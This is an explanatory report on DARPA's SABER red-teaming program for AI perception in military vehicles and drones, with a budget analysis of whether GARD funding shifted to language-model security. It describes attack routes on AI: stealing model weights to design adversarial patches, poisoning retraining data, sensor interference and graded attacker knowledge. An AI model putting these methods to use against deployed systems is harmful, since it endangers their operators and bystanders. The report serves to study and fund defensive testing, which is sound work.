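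SABER is good evidence that DARPA did not abandon perception attacks for language models. The agency announced it more than two years after ChatGPT's release and left language models out. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) told bidders to expect the drones to carry small models that interpret data rather than generate it. Nathaniel Bastian, the Army officer who manages the program, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that industry was already attacking generative models to find their weaknesses but was neglecting the "classic machine learning" inside battlefield systems.

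### The gap between laboratory and battlefield

Researchers have already shown that adversarial patches, poisoned training data and model theft can work. But the risk to deployed systems is "largely unknown", according to DARPA's *SABER* program page, because researchers usually had far more control over these tests than an enemy would have in battle.

DARPA's solicitation *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) identifies two common simplifications in earlier research. Researchers often start with the model's weights and direct control of its input, which an enemy would have to obtain. They also attack single images, but a moving vehicle's view of a patch keeps changing, and the camera's processing alters the picture further.

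DARPA treats the laboratory results as an upper bound on what attacks can do. This is reasonable for the model's error rate, because an attacker can't do better than control the input completely. It is less clearly reasonable for damage to a mission, because a vehicle might ignore one mislabeled picture or might stop because of it.

### The red team and its targets

DARPA planned to form a single red team, a group that attacks a system with its owner's consent to find weaknesses. Several contractors develop attack techniques, and another combines them into one toolkit. A government team, which may include staff from national laboratories, plans the exercises, carries out the attacks and measures the results. Other research teams provide vehicles and drones they have already built.

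Bidders could offer one narrow skill, such as printing patches or breaking into networks, because DARPA would combine the winners' skills itself. The government team both carries out the attacks and measures their success. In GARD, by contrast, DARPA had some teams build defenses and others test them.

The program has two exercises, one with ground vehicles and one with rotary-wing drones. The table combines details from the solicitation and from Bastian's (2025) slides for bidders, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*.

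| | Ground vehicle | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Likely sensors | Cameras, thermal sensors, GPS, lidar, radar | Cameras, possibly thermal sensors |
| Light | Daylight and the vehicle's own | Daylight only |
| Where an attacker can expect it | On predictable paths | From any direction |
| What the red team tries to reduce | Average speed | Share of missions completed |
| Planned site | Seattle | West Point, New York |

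Lidar measures distances with laser pulses. Because the vehicle's paths are predictable, an attacker can put a patch beside a track and know roughly how the vehicle will approach it, but a drone may never see the patch from the correct side.

The ground vehicles probably come from RACER, DARPA's program for driving off-road without GPS or maps. One bidder assumed this when asking about defeating the vehicle's color cameras and lidar. DARPA didn't confirm or correct the assumption, and replied only that the red team would have to consider several sensors. The planned site also suggests a link to RACER. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) lists Overland AI among the companies that came from the program, and Overland AI grew out of research at the University of Washington in Seattle.

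### One exercise from start to finish

An exercise lasts nine months and includes four experiments of about a week each, in months one, three, six and nine. With a ground vehicle, it might go as follows:

1. In month one, the vehicle drives across rough ground to a goal without interference. The government team then attacks it using only existing tools, for example with a patch on a board beside the track. This sets the baseline.
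2. Before the next experiment, a contractor finds a way into a computer that stores the vehicle's software and copies the model's weights.
3. The contractor in charge of the toolkit uses the weights to design a patch that should work from the angles and in the light expected on the course. Another contractor prints it on glare-resistant material.
4. In month three, the red team places the new patch and the vehicle drives again. The team repeats the process with better techniques in months six and nine.

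DARPA calls such a sequence of steps an "AI kill chain". The attack has to work through the AI, so the red team may steal weights to design a better patch, or change the weights or the sensor data to make the vehicle steer wrongly, but it may not take over the steering directly. It can also use electronic warfare, such as emitting energy that subtly distorts what a sensor records.

Another option is to poison the data that the owners use to retrain the model. DARPA gave the example of a vehicle that still does well on test ranges but badly in one particular environment. It said it would test poisoned data, but it didn't guarantee that the owners would train on that data. RACER's manager, Stuart Young, said his program had cut retraining time from weeks to a day. That helps soldiers in unfamiliar terrain, but it could make poisoning easier because it leaves less time to check the data.

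The red team starts without passwords, planted access or model weights. DARPA also plans to vary how much the attackers know, from "white box" through "gray box" (presumably partial knowledge) and "black box" to "hidden box". "Hidden box" probably resembles GARD's "blind" attacks, in which the attacker can't query the model. Comparing the four would show how much a stolen copy of the model helps an attacker, and therefore how much the owner gains by keeping the model secret.

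### Scoring the attackers

DARPA's main measure is the AI Red Team Effectiveness metric (ARTE):

ARTE = 1 / (θ_P × P + θ_T × T + θ_C × C)

P is the vehicle's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. T and C are the time and cost of the attack, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The three θ values are weights that add up to 1, and DARPA can change them between exercises.

Suppose the vehicle normally averages 10 mph and the baseline attack slows it to 6 mph, so P is 0.6. If T and C are both 0.5, and the weights are 0.5 for performance and 0.25 each for time and cost, the weighted sum is 0.55 and ARTE is 1.82. DARPA wants the score to rise 10 percent above the baseline by month three, 20 percent by month six and 40 percent by month nine. The month-nine target would be 2.55 in this example.

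The red team could reach that score by slowing the vehicle to about 2.9 mph with the same time and money, or by making the original attack with about 37 percent of the time and money and leaving the vehicle at 6 mph. A better score therefore doesn't always mean that the team found a more damaging attack, so a commander would need to see the speeds as well.

Comparing each experiment to the first is also a problem. Bastian hypothesizes that a red team with the new tools will assess these systems better than a team without them. But by month nine the team will have spent months learning about the same vehicle, so it might have improved even with the old tools. According to Bastian's slides, the driving conditions will also get harder, which could raise or lower the score. A second red team limited to existing tools would be a fairer comparison, but the published plan doesn't include one.

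The slides also seem to contain a mistake about the drones. They divide the mission failure rate by the normal success rate, so an attack that caused more failures would raise P and lower the red team's score. The solicitation's definition avoids this by comparing the same measure of performance with and without an attack.

### What changed after GARD

GARD mostly tested models on collections of images, while SABER tests whole machines outdoors. Camera data passes through several programs before a vehicle turns or brakes, and Bastian's slides mark eight points where an attacker could interfere. These include the scene in front of the sensor, the connection from the sensor, the training image database and the model itself. GARD's solicitation excluded model theft and didn't call for hacking computers or electronically interfering with sensors.

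DARPA also stopped asking for defenses, telling bidders that SABER "is not interested in defense", although the red team would share feedback with the vehicles' owners. SABER pays for new attacks, which GARD had barred its teams from inventing. Bastian wrote on one slide that no adequate tools existed for this kind of military testing. The slide links to the documentation of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which GARD had helped to develop.

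The two programs also treat the attacker's access differently. GARD planned to give attackers full access to the model by its third phase, which makes sense for testing a defense that should withstand any attacker. SABER requires its red team to gain access itself because the program is trying to estimate the risk from a real enemy. If SABER's red team fails, though, the vehicle may be secure or the team may have run out of time. A good score in GARD's Armory software was ambiguous in the same way.

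### What may stay secret

Many of SABER's findings will probably stay secret. Participants in the exercises need a SECRET clearance or higher. Contractors and their university partners must get DARPA's approval before they publish, and even their guide to what is classified is restricted. DARPA named the Pentagon's operational test office, an Army testing office and U.S. Cyber Command among the intended users of the results.

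Some of this secrecy is hard to avoid, since a list of attacks that work on a vehicle would help an enemy while the vehicle is in service. But it prevents outsiders from repeating the tests, as they could with GARD's public tools. It may also leave civilian users unaware of flaws. DARPA promotes RACER's driving software to investors for farming, mining and construction. If SABER finds a flaw in that software, a mining company using a related version might never hear of it.

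### Awards and progress to late 2026

At least three contractors have won SABER awards, worth about $12.6 million together:

- BAE Systems received $3.9 million in an award dated 1 February 2026, according to SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026).
- Lockheed Martin received $4.7 million, as reported in Military and Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026).
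- Kitware (2026), which also builds test software for AIQ, announced $4 million in May to develop physical attacks with Scientific Systems Company.

DARPA had told bidders to expect a start in early November 2025, so the program began about three months late. HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026) lists 51 bids and a two-year term for Lockheed Martin's contract, starting 1 February 2026. If the 24-month schedule began on that date, the ground-vehicle experiments would take place in June, August and November 2026 and February 2027, and the drone exercise would run from March to November 2027. The dates may be later, since Kitware announced its award only in May.

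DARPA does not appear to have published any results by late 2026, or to have confirmed that an experiment took place. The vehicles have meanwhile moved closer to use. In October 2026, four RACER vehicles searched for simulated enemies at Fort Knox, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*. They moved and detected targets on their own, but a person had to approve any shot. That person could reject a false target but would be less likely to catch a real one that the software missed.

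### Do laboratory attacks work in the field?

A skeptic could argue that the attacks SABER studies matter little outside the laboratory, because a printed patch seldom keeps working as distance, angle and weather vary, and a vehicle can check its camera against other sensors. The APRICOT photographs support the claim about patches, since even those designed for the most easily fooled detector made it report the intended object in only 17 percent of the photographs.

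A rate of 17 percent per picture could be harmless or serious, depending on how the vehicle uses its pictures. Suppose it takes ten pictures as it passes a patch, each with an independent 17 percent chance of showing a false obstacle. A vehicle that brakes after one false detection would brake on 84 percent of passes, while one that waits for three in a row would brake on about 3 percent. Real pictures taken moments apart resemble each other, so the errors would cluster and the gap between these rates would be smaller. APRICOT's still photographs can't show which case is closer to a real vehicle.

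Additional sensors should make a false obstacle harder to create. A printed picture of a person may fool a camera, but lidar would measure a flat board. If the vehicle brakes only when both sensors agree, the picture will not stop it. The drones have less of this protection because they may carry only cameras.

But SABER's red team only has to slow the ground vehicle down, which may not require making it detect a person who isn't there. DARPA describes RACER's software as becoming more cautious when the evidence is ambiguous, so a disagreement between a camera and a lidar might be enough. Extra sensors could therefore protect the vehicle from a specific false object but still give an attacker another way to delay it.

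An attacker who breaks into the connection between the sensors and the model can avoid the problems of distance and weather. But breaking in is difficult, and an attacker who succeeds may find it easier to disable the vehicle directly. SABER's rules exclude that kind of sabotage, so its scores won't show whether an enemy would bother to attack the AI.

The public evidence is inconclusive. Bastian claimed that nobody had practically demonstrated attacks on AI in "operational settings", or combined physical, cyber and electronic attacks with deceptive inputs. He wasn't claiming that such attacks work only on digital images, since his slides cite a 2017 paper by Eykholt and colleagues on physical attacks. The skeptic is right that a patch alone can do less than results on single images suggest, but that is a reason to test the vehicles rather than assume they are safe.

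## Was the money moved from image robustness to language models?

DARPA probably did not move money from image robustness to language models. It let GARD's funding run out on schedule and started new programs, and the public figures show no transfer between them. IARPA did turn part of TrojAI toward language models while the program was still running. It is less clear whether GARD's research teams did the same with their own awards.

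People who say that an agency "redirected" money can mean four different things:

- The agency renamed a budget line or emptied it into another.
- A team with a running award changed the subject of its research.
- Teams from an old program won awards from a new one.
- The agency put new money into a new subject while an old program expired.

### The known sums

GARD cost little by the end. The Pentagon requested $10 million for it in fiscal 2024 and nothing for fiscal 2025, according to budget documents cited by DefenseScoop. The table compares these requests with the known sums for DARPA's later programs.

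| Fiscal year | GARD | AIxCC | SABER | AIQ | AI Forge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $10 million (request) | $21 million (prizes) | – | – | – |
| 2025 | Zero (request) | $8.5 million (prizes) | – | $3.7 million (one contract) | – |
| 2026 | – | – | $12.6 million (three contracts) | – | No active projects by late August |

A dash means a figure is missing, not that DARPA spent nothing. The AIQ figure covers Kitware's contract, which the company described in 2025, but not SRI's award or any others.

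DARPA's *AIxCC* gives the contest's total prize money as $29.5 million, including $7 million for small businesses in the initial phase. The rest went to the finalists ($14 million) and the winners ($8.5 million). The small-business prizes probably belong to fiscal 2024, when the semifinal took place. ARPA-H helped run the contest, so some of the money may not have been DARPA's.

None of these figures is a program's actual spending for a year. Finding that would require going through DARPA's justification books, which explain the agency's budget to Congress program by program. The table's figures come from press reports and award announcements instead, and they measure different things. A request is what the Pentagon asks Congress for, and Congress may approve more or less. A contract's value covers its whole term, which is two years for Lockheed Martin's SABER award. A prize rewards a result,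 and may be more or less than the team spent to achieve it.

AIxCC wasn't necessarily the bigger program, even though its prizes came to almost three times GARD's last request. That request, for $10 million, covered GARD's final year, and DARPA programs often cost more in the middle. In *Information & Communications Technology* (2019), part of a justification book, DARPA requested about $26 million each for two AI programs that were well under way. If GARD ever cost that much a year, two years of it would have exceeded all of AIxCC's prizes.

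### Did DARPA move GARD to another budget line?

DARPA's budget consists of large lines, called program elements, each divided into projects that contain the individual programs. For fiscal 2020, the year GARD's research was due to start, DARPA requested $442.6 million for the Information and Communications Technology line, including $161.2 million for its AI project. The eight programs listed under that project account for the full $161.2 million, and GARD isn't one of them. So DARPA must have planned to pay for GARD from somewhere else, perhaps the cybersecurity project in the same line.

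The 2019 document also shows how DARPA records programs that leave a budget line. A computer-chip program called HIVE had $18 million in fiscal 2018 and nothing afterward, with a note that it had moved to another line. Funding for a contest for radios that share the airwaves fell from $25.2 million to $2 million in a year, which DARPA attributed to "program completion". GARD's fall from $10 million to nothing also looks like program completion, since DefenseScoop reported that GARD was wrapping up and didn't mention a move.

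DARPA did regroup its budget lines, but not until fiscal 2026, two years after GARD's last request. The budget-data site HigherGov lists the changes line by line:

| Budget line | Earlier figure | Fiscal 2026 request |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Research Sciences | $293.1 million (enacted, fiscal 2025) | Zero |
| Information and Communications Technology | $333.0 million (request, fiscal 2024) | Zero |
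| Emerging Opportunities | New line | $360.5 million |
| Advanced Enabling Technologies | New line | $345.6 million |
| DARPA Advanced Technology Development | Zero through fiscal 2025 | $1,733.5 million |

Most of this is old work under new names. HigherGov's *Emerging Opportunities* describes that line as consolidating and expanding earlier basic research. About $1.4 billion of the request for the largest new line was for projects previously in the Network-Centric Warfare Technology line, according to Forecast International's *DARPA’s Advanced Technology Development and Commercialization* (2026). Comparing only the names could wrongly suggest that DARPA had abandoned basic research in computing and created an entirely new $1.7 billion program.

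The regrouping came too late to explain GARD's disappearance, but it makes the later programs harder to follow. HigherGov's *Defense Research Sciences* lists AI Forge under a budget line for which DARPA requested nothing in fiscal 2026, so any request for AI Forge that year must be in another line. HigherGov's *Advanced Enabling Technologies* and *Making, Maintaining, Supply Chain and Logistics* both describe new lines that include AI, so a line's name is a poor guide to where a program's money is. Part of the largest new line is classified, according to HigherGov's *DARPA Advanced Technology Development*, and the public budget doesn't describe the classified programs.

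Even without regrouping, DARPA's budget lines can change by far more than GARD cost. In 2019 DARPA expected the Information and Communications Technology line to reach $506.3 million in fiscal 2024. The actual request for that year was $333.0 million, according to HigherGov's *Information & Communications Technology*. The difference is more than 17 times GARD's last request, so nobody could detect the movement of $10 million in totals like these.

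### Did running awards change subject?

TrojAI turned to language models while the program was underway. But its teams were still looking for trojans, so IARPA had extended the original problem to a new kind of model rather than replacing it.

Whether GARD money moved to language models is still an open question. If a professor with a GARD award had started studying jailbreaks in 2023, the money would have stayed in the same award, and DARPA's budget would have looked the same.

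Congress's rules for moving money wouldn't reveal such a change either. An agency must go through a formal process called reprogramming to shift a large sum after Congress has approved it. Senate Appropriations Committee guidance for fiscal 2026 sets the threshold for research money at $15 million. GARD's entire final request was below this, although the threshold may have been different in 2024. A change of subject within an award also wouldn't move money between budget lines.

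### Did the same teams win the new awards?

Several did. SRI International went from GARD and TrojAI to AIQ, IBM from GARD to BENGAL, and Carnegie Mellon from TrojAI to BENGAL.

The University of Maryland is the best example with award amounts for both kinds of work. *DARPA Awards $3.1M for ML Researchers to Counter Rising Threat of Attacks*, from the University of Maryland Institute for Advanced Computer Studies, describes an award to improve defenses against altered inputs and poisoned training data. GARD covered the same subjects and funded papers by Maryland researchers, so the award was probably part of GARD. The university later shared a $1.8 million DARPA award with New York University for work on language models, including jailbreaks.

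But these awards are weak evidence that DARPA or IARPA moved money between subjects. The agencies invited proposals for the new programs, and an organization with experience of attacks on AI would have had a good chance of winning regardless of what happened to its old award. SRI in particular is a large contractor that works on many government programs. The evidence would be stronger if DARPA had given GARD's teams new awards without a competition.

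Some teams stayed with images, including Two Six Technologies and IBM in their work for the Pentagon's AI office. Kitware won contracts under both AIQ and SABER, so it now works on language models and attacks against vehicles.

### New programs while old ones expired

This meaning fits DARPA's record best. The agency announced AIxCC while GARD was still running, opened AIQ to proposals as GARD was ending, and awarded SABER's first contracts more than a year after GARD's last budgeted year.

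DARPA had replaced programs in this way long before ChatGPT. In its fiscal 2020 request, it planned to start three AI programs at a combined cost of $63.7 million while several others wound down. One of those was for translating languages with little training data. Its funding fell from $19.2 million in fiscal 2018 to $9.1 million and then $4 million, but this does not show that DARPA had lost interest in language.

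If DARPA's total budget is roughly fixed, letting a program expire makes room for another, just as moving the money would. But GARD's $10 million would then have made room for everything DARPA started afterward, including SABER, so there would be no reason to single out language models as the beneficiary.

GARD's funding was also small compared with what DARPA sought for AI as a whole. The fiscal 2025 budget included an additional $310 million for AI Forward, a DARPA initiative on trustworthy AI, according to a White House fact sheet that DefenseScoop quoted. That is 31 times GARD's request the year before. DARPA also said it had invested more than $2 billion since 2018 in AI Next, an earlier campaign.

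Language models were only one of DARPA's interests. *The big AI research DARPA is funding this year* (Defense One, 2024) reports that the agency wanted more money in fiscal 2025 for AI projects including work on human-machine teams, reasoning and systems that follow the Pentagon's ethical principles. Perhaps the most important, in Defense One's view, was a program to let ordinary commercial drones operate on their own. Such drones must interpret sensor data, so DARPA was funding the development of more systems that perception attacks threaten.

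Inside Defense reported that the Pentagon's fiscal 2025 plan proposed cutting DARPA's sensor portfolio by more than $900 million over five years, compared with its previous plan. The cut doesn't show a move away from protecting image models from deception, because the portfolio was for improving surveillance and targeting. According to Inside Defense, DARPA's justification book contained no explanation for the cut, so it isn't known where the money was supposed to go.

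### What is public about TrojAI and BENGAL

IARPA's money is part of the intelligence budget, most of which the government keeps secret. The government publishes a yearly total for national intelligence programs, but this is far too broad to show spending on a single research effort.

The Army Research Office's 2019 staffing plan for TrojAI works out at about 18 to 22 full-time people. At a guessed $150,000 per person per year, including overhead, the planned research would have cost about $3 million a year. That excludes the test team and its computers, and the program may have grown after IARPA signed up four lead contractors.

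For BENGAL there is even less to go on. IARPA's term for it, "super seedling", implies a small budget but not a particular figure.

IARPA probably didn't plan BENGAL as a replacement for TrojAI, since it asked for BENGAL proposals while TrojAI was still running. IARPA could still have funded BENGAL with money that TrojAI no longer needed, but outsiders don't have the budget figures to check.

### The reasons officials gave

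While GARD was running, DARPA justified it in budget documents by arguing that existing defenses were "brittle" because researchers had focused on individual attacks and tested their defenses poorly. When the funding stopped, DARPA didn't claim that GARD had solved the problem or that language models had made it less important, at least in the budget documents as DefenseScoop reported them.

In March 2024, Turek described his office's broader goal as "highly trustworthy AI that we can bet our lives on", which covers both image and language models. He also said it was "really difficult to sum up" DARPA's AI work as a whole, since about 70 percent of its programs involved AI, machine learning or autonomy. A count of DARPA's AI spending would therefore include most of the agency's programs and wouldn't separate security research from other work.

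Federal reports on AI research have a similar limitation. NITRD, the program that coordinates federal computing research, publishes funding by agency and broad subject area. Its figures can show whether an agency spends more on AI, but not whether it has moved money from research on attacks against image models to research on attacks against language models.

DARPA had different reasons for its newer programs. It started SABER because industry had neglected battlefield systems. With AI Forge, DARPA (2026) hoped to draw investment from leading AI companies. If that works, much of the later money will come from those companies, and anyone judging by DARPA's budget will underestimate how much research follows.

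DARPA traces AI Forge to the White House's action plan of July 2025, but the program may be slightly older. HigherGov's description of Defense Research Sciences names AI Forge and accompanies budget data that the site dates to 30 June 2025. Either DARPA was already planning the program when the White House called for it, or it reused the name of an earlier effort.

### Cyber Command's much larger request

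The military is preparing to spend far more on using AI than it is known to spend on protecting AI from deception. U.S. Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in computer networks, requested $5 million for its "AI for Cyber Operations" program for fiscal 2026 and $138 million for fiscal 2027. Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* reported that the $5 million was the command's first dedicated request for AI.

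The new request is nearly 14 times GARD's last one and 11 times the combined value of the three known SABER contracts. But Cyber Command doesn't plan to keep spending at that rate. It expects to need $124 million in fiscal 2028, $50 million in 2029 and $47 million in 2030.

In the budget documents, Cyber Command cited competition with China and argued that its operators need AI to process data and respond to threats faster than people can alone. It wants to use AI to plan attacks, analyze malware and track adversaries. Some of the money would give staff access to language models on networks at several classification levels. Congress had also required the command, in a 2023 defense law, to draw up a five-year plan for AI.

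This money didn't come from GARD, which belonged to a different organization and had ended two years before the command's first request. It also isn't mainly for research on attacks against AI. The closest item to such research is "AI assurance", which generally means checking that a system is reliable and secure. The command lists it with model training, staff development and other supporting work, and Breaking Defense doesn't report how much of the $138 million would go to it.
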